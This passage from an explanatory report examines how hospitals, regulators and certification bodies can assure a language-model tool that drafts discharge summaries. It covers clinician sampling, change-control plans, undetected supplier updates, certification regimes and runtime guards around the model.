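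| The filter rejects more than five drafts in a week | The drafts are complete | Clinicians read those drafts and 50 others |
| Doctors' edits rise or fall by a third in a month | The drafts are complete, or doctors repair them | Clinicians compare signed summaries with the records |
| Two similar complaints arrive in a month | The drafts are complete, and the guide covers what matters | Turn the tool off |
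| New doctors join the wards | Doctors repair incomplete drafts | Repeat the trial with them |
| 30 April 2027 | The top claim | Renew the case or stop |

Some of these signals are ambiguous. If doctors make fewer edits, the drafts may have improved or the doctors may have stopped reading them.

A lack of signals is even harder to interpret. With the tool off at night, the wards produce about 900 drafts a month. Suppose an update raises the omission rate from 1 draft in 200 to 1 in 50, doctors fully repair half of the incomplete drafts, and the receiving clinicians report one in ten of the rest. The hospital would expect 0.9 complaints a month. It would receive two or more in 23 per cent of months and none in 41 per cent, compared with none in 80 per cent before the update. The omission rate could therefore stay at four times the limit for months before complaints activated the trigger.

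The logs cannot record an omission that nobody noticed. Recognising an incomplete draft takes a clinician with the full record, after the launch as well as before it. If clinicians read 100 randomly chosen drafts each month, they would have an 80 per cent chance of finding at least one omission in the first month after such an update. This would take about 33 hours a month, which should be included in the tool's running costs.

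### Approving changes in advance

Regulators can speed up updates to medical devices by approving some of them in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, and the regulator reviews the plan along with the device. The main American guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). It divides a plan into a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The 2025 edition keeps this structure.

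The changes have to be specific and testable, and the manufacturer has to set the acceptance criteria in advance. If a change passes, the manufacturer can release it without a new application. If a change fails and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the change. The manufacturer also has to compare each new version with both the original device and the previous version, which guards against a gradual decline over many small updates.

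In one of FDA's hypothetical examples, a patient monitor sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as its sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original. The retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new application before claiming this ability, because the plan contained no method for testing it.

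Such a plan can cover a property that people have to judge. FDA allows clinicians' evaluations to serve as the reference standard, and asks manufacturers how many clinicians took part, what qualifications and information they had, and how they settled disagreements. It also asks whether the clinicians' errors might be correlated with the device's. If a regulator treated the drafting tool as a medical device, its plan could include this rule:

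- A new release of the same model may replace the old one if clinicians who catch at least 80 per cent of planted omissions read 748 fresh drafts, using the current grading guide, and find none incomplete.

A full plan would need a similar rule for patients on ten or more medicines. The rule saves time for the regulator but not for the clinicians. It also cannot cover a change to the grading guide, because that would change what counts as a pass.

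Delegates at the MHRA workshop thought a plan should also exclude any change whose effects the manufacturer cannot adequately monitor. Complaints and edit logs are not adequate for monitoring the drafting tool, so its plan would also have to commit someone to the monthly readings. British regulations do not yet formally provide for these plans, though the MHRA supports them. American manufacturers can already use them, but Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that most makers of AI devices do not.

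FDA is considering a larger shift for medical devices that use generative AI, which it set out in a discussion paper in August 2026. The agency asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Monitoring could include repeated benchmark tests, clinicians' reviews of sampled outputs, and checks for declining performance. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is not draft guidance, and invites comments until 19 October.

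Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get medical devices approved, favours accepting less study before launch in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. Its *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) argues that a study before launch measures one version on one group of patients, while monitoring catches failures that nobody could have predicted. The argument is good when a program can detect the failures. But clinicians have to find omissions by reading, so the exchange only postpones that work, and patients bear the risk until it is done.

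### Updates that nobody announces

All of these methods depend on the hospital knowing when the model has changed, but a hospital that rents a model over the internet may not know. Its daily check compares the version number the supplier reports with the one on file, so the check will pass if the supplier changes the model but keeps the same number.

Even a small change can matter. The law firm Hall Render (2026) notes that a supplier's model may influence a device's refusals and content policies. Suppose the supplier tightens its policy on self-harm, and the model starts omitting overdose details from its drafts. The hospital's filter would still find every coded prescription and appointment, so it would release the drafts.

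In its discussion paper, FDA asks how manufacturers should detect and evaluate suppliers' changes. The manufacturer cannot pass this job to the supplier. According to the law firm Covington (2026), FDA makes clear that the manufacturer must evaluate the finished device, not just the model inside it.

In 2024 Innolitics suggested to FDA that a manufacturer could repeat a performance test every night to catch unannounced changes. The hospital could do this with its stored records. The program would have to compare which listed facts appear and ignore the phrasing, which can vary between runs. If a change affects 1 patient in 200, a set of 50 records has a 22 per cent chance of including anyone affected, and rerunning the same 50 every night does not raise that chance. With all 748 records the chance is 98 per cent. The test could still miss the change if the supplier used the new version for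 only some of its customers' requests.

When a nightly test finds a change, only the 30 or so drafts written since the previous test are in doubt, whereas a problem found in the monthly readings could affect 900. The test does not show whether the new model is safe to use, so clinicians still have to read its drafts.

Preventing silent changes is better than detecting them. The hospital could insist on a contract that fixes the model for six months and requires at least ten weeks' notice of any replacement. It could also run a model with published weights on its own computers, where it could detect any change to the files by checking their hash. Either choice means doing without some of the supplier's improvements and security fixes.

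The FDA is also considering a voluntary scheme in which model developers would give it confidential information about their models that device manufacturers could cite in their applications. Innolitics reports that the information could include commitments to announce updates, but that the agency recognises developers have "limited incentive to disclose". Advance notice would give the hospital time to prepare, but clinicians would still have to assess how the update affects the summaries.

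If the supplier will not commit to a fixed version or to giving notice of changes, the hospital cannot show that the system in use is the one it examined. Without that subclaim, the top claim lacks support, no matter how many drafts the clinicians have read. The doctors, who already write their own summaries at night, would then have to write them during the day too.

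## What certification bodies can accept for systems built on language models

The medical director had read the assurance case about her own wards and could question it, and she accepted it. Suppose a second hospital wants the same drafting tool. Its managers can't repeat all that work, so they ask whether anyone has certified the tool.

A certificate that strangers will rely on needs more than a persuasive case. The certifier has to fix its criteria before it assesses anyone, or a supplier could pass by arguing for weaker criteria. Another competent assessor should reach the same verdict, or suppliers will look for the most lenient assessor. The certificate also has to identify what passed, which may be a company, one version of a model or a whole product in a particular setting. It usually has a legal effect too. Under EU product law, for example, authorities presume that a product built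 to certain official standards, called harmonised standards, meets the corresponding legal requirements.

### Would two assessors agree?

Existing machinery standards address software faults with tables that list the measures engineers should take at each integrity level. A safety function's integrity level rises with the amount of risk it must remove. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, explain why this approach does not work for learned software. At the highest level, a function may fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but they put the usual error rate of learned classifiers at between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000. The standards also do not quantify how effective each software measure is, so nobody could check that a new table for AI was as strict as the old one. Adler and Klaes therefore want each manufacturer to argue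 in an assurance case that its chosen measures are sufficient.

They presented this proposal at a workshop in the German project ExamAI, to people from industry, accident insurers, work-safety bodies and standards committees. One problem was that different auditors should ideally reach the same result, but nobody had agreed on when to accept a case. A British framework for self-driving vehicles specified how to assess a safety case but not the criteria for passing. AMLAS, the York method for learned components, does not define "sufficiently safe" either, as the two researchers wrote for KAN, a German commission on work safety and standards.

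Small differences between assessors can add up to opposite verdicts. Suppose a case has 20 steps that need judgement, and each assessor independently accepts any given step 97 per cent of the time. An assessor who has to accept every step will pass the case with probability 0.97²⁰, or 54 per cent. Two assessors then reach the same verdict with probability

0.54² + 0.46² ≈ 0.50,

which is no better than tossing two coins. If clearer criteria raised acceptance of each step to 99.5 per cent, the two would agree 83 per cent of the time. Cutting the case to five judged steps, with no better criteria, would give 76 per cent.

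ExamAI proposed that every assurance case make the same two claims near the top: that the developer has reduced the probability of failure as far as practicable, and that the remaining probability is below a target figure. Assessors can check the second claim if they have a test oracle, but to assess the first they still have to decide what was practicable.

Participants in the project's discussions also raised practical objections. Few people know both safety engineering and data science. Suppliers want to keep their designs secret, and a reviewer who can't see inside a component will miss some of the arguments against it. A checklist takes less thought than an assurance case and can be cheaper. Adler and Klaes recommended trial projects, support for standards work and a change of culture among both safety engineers and AI developers.

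Since then, the law has moved faster than the practice of assessment. Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*, point out that the EU's AI Act and its new Machinery Regulation now provide a legal basis for AI in safety components. Neither law mentions assurance arguments, though some newer technical standards require them. The researchers still find no concrete method for assessing such components that notified bodies accept. (A notified body is an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess products under EU law.)

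An inspector may check a sensor by testing whether it detects a black cylinder, but a learned system could memorise a whole published catalogue of such tests, so publishing one would not be enough. Locherer and colleagues suggest that certifiers keep representative test data secret or supervise projects during development. Secret data would also stop a supplier from tuning its model to known patient records, but clinicians would still have to judge the drafts. The paper's main proposal is an assurance argument with precise claims that an assessor can check quickly. It matches the features of such an argument to the legal requirements but reports no trial with assessors, so it does not show whether verdicts would become more consistent.

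### What a certificate covers

The word "certified" can refer to very different things.

| Regime | What passes | Who decides | Evidence about a property that people have to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company's system for managing AI | A certification body | Records showing that the company manages the property, not that a product has it |
| UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 | A safety argument for an autonomous product, or for AI in a road vehicle | An assessor | Any evidence the argument can justify, including expert judgement |
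| Medical device approval | A device for a stated use | A regulator or notified body | Clinicians' ratings, collected under a written protocol |
| Aviation | Equipment as part of an aircraft | An aviation authority | Little, unless engineers can turn the property into requirements they can verify |
| EU AI Act | A high-risk system for its intended purpose | The provider or a notified body | Technical documents, tests against limits set in advance, and a judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable |

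ISO/IEC 42001 is the easiest to misread. An auditor checks whether a company assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and reviews its own work. In July 2025, ISO and IEC added ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for certifiers. According to IEC (2025), it supports their "competence, consistency and reliability", and BSI, Britain's national standards body, presented it as protection against a "wild west" of unchecked providers. The new standard should make certifiers more likely to agree about the same company, but it does not require them to read a discharge summary. A supplier's management system could therefore be sound, with excellent records of the omission rate, even if that rate is poor.

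UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, and ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification for AI in road vehicles, are closest to the subject of these assurance cases. Both require an argument that the product is safe. UL 4600 specifies what the case has to address, but it sets no pass mark for safety and leaves open how much evidence is enough. It also calls for developers to attach safety performance indicators to claims. In an example from Locherer and colleagues, if a system that detects people misses someone in five successive frames, the indicator shows that a claim in the safety case may be false. Such an indicator works only if the misses can be recognised, and the hospital has no way to recognise omissions. Neither document was written for a hospital's drafting tool, though the hospital could borrow the form.

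Medical device regulators have the most experience with properties that people have to judge. Because the FDA accepts clinicians' evaluations as a reference standard, it can approve a device for a particular use without a program that recognises every correct answer. It can also approve some changes to a device in advance. The FDA is still consulting on devices that generate free text, so it is unsettled how far these practices will extend to them.

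In aviation, DO-178C requires developers to trace each requirement for ordinary software to code and tests, a process poorly suited to properties that people must judge. Adler and Klaes cite NASA researchers who consider assurance cases the best way to certify increasingly autonomous aircraft systems, but they found no explicit mention of such cases in the European aviation agency's guidance of the time. The agency's second paper on machine learning, from 2024, covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, but not more autonomous ones. Aviation bodies are still working on fuller rules. For now, a developer could more plausibly get approval for a language model that suggests a checklist to a pilot than for one that decides which items on it matter, and even the first would need strict limits on what its suggestions can do.

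### The AI Act's postponed assessment

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. This class covers products already subject to safety law, such as medical devices, if they need third-party assessment, and systems for a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. According to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The core requirements did not change. A supplier therefore has more time to prepare its evidence, but a buyer in October 2026 can't yet expect to see the assessment that the Act will require.

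Draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May would make it hard to avoid classification as high-risk. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that a high-risk system remains so even if a person checks its output, so sign-off by the hospital's doctors would not change its system's classification. Developers also couldn't avoid this classification by dividing a high-risk task among several AI agents, because the guidelines treat the combination as one system.

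For most of the listed high-risk uses, including hiring, the provider assesses its own compliance, and no outsider has to examine the system. For machinery, Locherer and colleagues describe three routes through a notified body, which can examine a sample of the product, each individual unit, or the manufacturer's quality system, so two machines with the same mark may have been examined quite differently. The AI Act adds a review of technical documents, in which the notified body can ask for data, further tests and access to the model. Their paper does not cover the July amendment, which simplified some procedures, so details may have changed.

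Properties that need human judgement can in principle pass under the Act. Developers must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", and the hospital's limit of 1 draft in 200 would fit that description if clinicians did the scoring. The Act also requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, which no program can decide. No harmonised standard yet specifies how many drafts to read, how to check the readers or what failure rate to accept, so two notified bodies could reasonably answer those questions differently.

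### Audits and registered auditors

Legislators can also regulate the people who audit AI companies. Under the 2025 text of California AB 1405, auditors enrol with a state agency, which also takes complaints about them. Illinois SB 315 instead concerns independent audits of AI developers.

An audit becomes certification only if an authorised body uses it to decide that something meets stated requirements. An auditor can write a useful report that lists failings and leaves readers to decide what to do about them. If the auditor checks whether a developer followed its own safety policy, a favourable finding shows only that it did, and the policy might require very little. Even a demanding audit of a developer does not cover the prompt, filter or doctors at a hospital that uses the developer's model.

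Registering auditors gives still less information about a product. The second hospital could find out who the auditor is and perhaps whether anyone has complained about her, but not whether she would notice a missing allergy. A register would be more useful for properties that have to be judged if auditors had to publish how often they caught planted faults. Audit laws can still make certification more credible later by giving outsiders practice and access. Access matters because an auditor with only the limited access of the lowest AI Assurance Level would have to take most of a developer's account on trust.

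### A scheme designed for language models

*A Certification Scheme for Large Language Models-Based Applications* (Bena, Anisetti and colleagues, May 2026) proposes a way to certify applications whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. Ordinary certification uses a fixed set of tests with expected results for each property. A language model may satisfy a property in several acceptable ways, so the scheme lists the alternatives and records which ones the application showed.

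A certification authority first writes a certification model, which is a pair (p, B), where p is the name of the property, such as robustness, and B is a map of the behaviours compatible with it. The map is a hypergraph, a diagram in which one arrow can connect several steps to several others. This lets the authority, for example, require three checks to succeed together before the assessment moves on, or allow either of two routes. Each step specifies what to examine and how, and a rule determines the next step from the result.

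Evidence can come from four places:

- Pre-training, when the model learns from a very large body of text.
- Adaptation, when developers specialise it by further training or with examples in the prompt.
- Inference, when it receives a request and produces an answer.
- The artefact, meaning what the answer does when somebody reads it or another program uses it.

In one of the paper's examples, the application writes configuration files for online services, and the assessor asks for a service that stays available if one machine fails. Either of two designs may be acceptable. If the file runs several copies of the service without balancing the load, the assessor checks that it can route traffic between them. If the file uses automatic load balancing, the assessor checks that it sets a minimum and maximum number of copies.

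An accredited laboratory works through the map, records the evidence and removes any step that fails, along with the routes that depend on it. If at least one complete route to the overall verdict remains, the authority signs a certificate that includes the original map and the behaviours the laboratory verified. A buyer can then see what the certifier meant by "robust", which a certificate without them would not show.

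But an application needs to satisfy only the least demanding route in the map. In the example, one route to a robustness certificate requires evidence about pre-training and adaptation but none about the application's outputs, so it would certify the application on process evidence alone. Where a supplier keeps its training secret, Bena and colleagues let the assessor leave that part out or rely on whatever documents are available, so two certificates for the same property may also rest on different kinds of evidence.

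### What the Milan experiment showed

The team tried the scheme on an application that checks the security of cloud systems. They assessed three parts of the application separately and used programs to score all the results.

| What the part does | Property | Rule for passing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selects security checks from a list | The order of the list does not affect the selection | The authority sets a limit on how far two selections may differ | With four models, the selections overlapped by 24 to 48 per cent on average |
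| Explains results to users | Readability | At least one of five explanations meets each of two readability limits, for every result | Failed with all four styles of prompt |
| Writes deployment files | Security | At least one of ten files has three required settings | One model passed with all four styles of prompt, the other with two |

For the first part, the researchers gave each of four models the same lists of checks in two different orders and compared its selections. Gemma, the smallest model, did best, with an average overlap of 48 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 did worst, with 24 per cent. Random selection would average about 21 per cent on the same mix of list lengths, so DeepSeek-R1's selections were barely more stable than chance. Some of the differences may be ordinary variation, because a model can give different answers to the same list in the same order. Stability is also a weak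 measure of how good the selections are, since a program that always chose the checks whose names came first in the alphabet would get a perfect score.

The team measured the explanations' readability with two formulas and did not ask any non-experts to read an explanation and say what it meant. One formula uses syllable counts and sentence length, and the other compares the words with a list of familiar ones. The explanations passed the first but failed the second because they contained too many unfamiliar words, which is unsurprising for explanations of cloud security. Removing the technical terms would have improved the score but might have made the explanations wrong.

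The rule for passing matters even more in the third part. With one style of prompt, the older of the two models, CodeLlama, passed although only one of its ten files had all the required settings. The researchers note that developers often generate several answers and keep the best. This works if a program can identify the best one, as it can with security settings, and if the certificate also covers that program. The same rule would be dangerous for discharge summaries. If half of a model's drafts were incomplete, a set of five would still include at least one complete draft 97 per cent of the time, but the doctor would have no quick way to tell which.

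The experiment shows that a laboratory can carry out the procedure and can refuse a certificate. It does not test whether two authorities would draw the same map, which matters because they have to list every acceptable behaviour by hand. The hospital could enter its clinicians' review of 748 drafts as a step in the map. This would record the clinicians' judgement clearly, but it would not make another panel more likely to agree with it.

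### Trusting the model or guarding it

A certifier can avoid some of these difficulties by relying less on the model. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) distinguishes two approaches. Developers can try to make the model trustworthy through training, testing and built-in safeguards, and rely on that in the assurance case. Or they can assume the model will sometimes fail and surround it with simpler components, called guards, that check it while it runs. Most real systems combine the two. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer guards for serious risks, because tests alone can't give enough confidence and nobody understands the internal workings of a large model well enough to make up the shortfall.

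A safeguard needs its own source of information. Suppose a self-driving car uses a learned model to interpret camera images, and a separate program checks that the planned route avoids every obstacle the model has detected. If the model fails to detect a pedestrian, the program approves a route that would hit her. A forward-looking radar connected directly to the emergency brakes does not depend on the model, and engineers can assure it by ordinary means. A second learned model with different sensors is only partly independent, since both models may fail to detect the same things. Safeguards built into a language model have the same weakness as the route-checking program, because they depend on the same interpretation of the request as the answer does.

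External guards appeal to certifiers mainly because the evidence about them does not depend on the model. If the hospital's filter rejects every draft that lacks a coded allergy, it will still do so after the supplier replaces the model without notice, as long as the drafts keep the same format and all pass through the filter. Certifiers know how to assess such a program and are likely to agree in their assessments.

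Guards work well when a program can recognise a bad output. If a language model proposes a timetable or a piece of code, a conventional tool can check it against explicit rules, regardless of how the model produced it. Restricting the system's purpose also helps. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a medical advice system has no need to ask its language model how to make chemical weapons, so its developers can block such requests.

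When only a person can recognise a bad output, the guard has the same problem as a test without an oracle. It would have to understand the situation well enough to judge the answer. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that guards based on ethical principles and other general rules give only weak assurance. Even a guard with good rules may lack the facts it needs to apply them. For instance, when someone asks a model to rewrite a passage, the guard may be unable to distinguish a non-native speaker from a plagiarist.

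The hospital faces a milder version of this. Suppose 2 drafts in 100 omit something, half of them a coded item and half a needed fact from the free text. The filter stops all of the first kind. A second language model, acting as another guard, stops 30 per cent of the second kind. The share of drafts that get through with an omission is

0.01 × 0 + 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.7 per cent,

which is above the limit of 1 in 200, and no improvement to the filter can reduce it. The hospital could measure the second guard and claim credit for what it catches, but that again takes clinicians who read drafts.

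People can also act as guards, but they often trust automation too much or ignore it. Bloomfield and Rushby add that a person and a model may understand a situation so differently that neither is a good judge of the other. An assurance case that relies on a person therefore needs separate evidence of how well that person performs, as the hospital found with its signing doctors.

Developers can fix faults that come to light in use, but how much this helps depends on how the failures are distributed among the faults. Bloomfield and Rushby borrow an example from the safety researcher Philip Koopman. One system has 100 serious faults, each appearing once in 100 million uses. Another has 100,000, each appearing once in 100 billion uses. Both systems fail about once in a million uses. After a billion uses, the first system's developers will have seen practically all of its faults, while the second's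 will have seen about 1 per cent. A certifier who accepts a promise to fix problems as they arise should ask which kind of system this is. A system that handles free text seems more likely to be the second kind, because the situations it meets are endlessly varied.

### What judgement could support at different stakes

One example is a tool that drafts minutes of the hospital's committee meetings. The chair was present, reads the draft before anyone else and can easily correct it later. If raters who catch 80 per cent of planted omissions read 200 randomly chosen drafts and find no missing decision, the certifier can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 draft in 50 omits one. It could reasonably certify that result for meetings of this kind. To check its own consistency, the certifier could give a second panel the same recordings and drafts, with some decisions removed from the drafts,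 and compare the verdicts. The assurance case could rest almost entirely on judgement here, since the claim is modest and mistakes do little harm.

Discharge summaries are closer to advice, because the next clinician acts on them and the patient may suffer if they are wrong. A certifier could still accept the clinicians' readings as evidence, but for a much narrower claim than "this tool writes complete summaries". It might certify that, when a particular version is used on adult medical wards with notes in English, fewer than 1 draft in 200 omits an item the grading guide requires. The certificate would have to include the guide and the raters' detection rate, and the confidence level would depend on both. The certificate should also exclude the signing doctors' corrections unless someone had measured them at that hospital.

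Such a certificate would save the second hospital some work, but the hospital would still need to read a sample of its own drafts and try the tool with its own staff, because its patients, records and doctors are different. If its family doctors disagreed with the guide about what the next clinician needs, the certificate would be based on criteria they did not share.

Now suppose the supplier lets the model change prescriptions without asking anyone. If the hospital allows at most one harmful change in a million, clinicians who catch 80 per cent of such errors would have to review about 3.75 million changes and find none harmful to show that the system meets that limit. At 20 minutes each, the review would take one person more than 600 years of full-time work, and it would have to be repeated for each new version. Expert judgement could still help to list the hazards and decide which actions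 to forbid, but it could not show that the failure rate is low enough.

Under the machinery standards that Adler and Klaes describe, engineers should remove a hazard by design if they can, add a protective mechanism if they can't, and rely on warnings only for what is left. For the prescribing tool, this would mean not letting the tool change prescriptions for dangerous drugs, checking every other change with a conventional program, and only then writing instructions for staff. A certifier could accept a claim that the tool never prescribes a drug to which the patient has a recorded allergy, because that program can enforce it, but not a claim that the tool prescribes wisely. If the hospital also needs wise prescribing, a doctor or pharmacist has to approve each change, and the tool goes back to giving advice.
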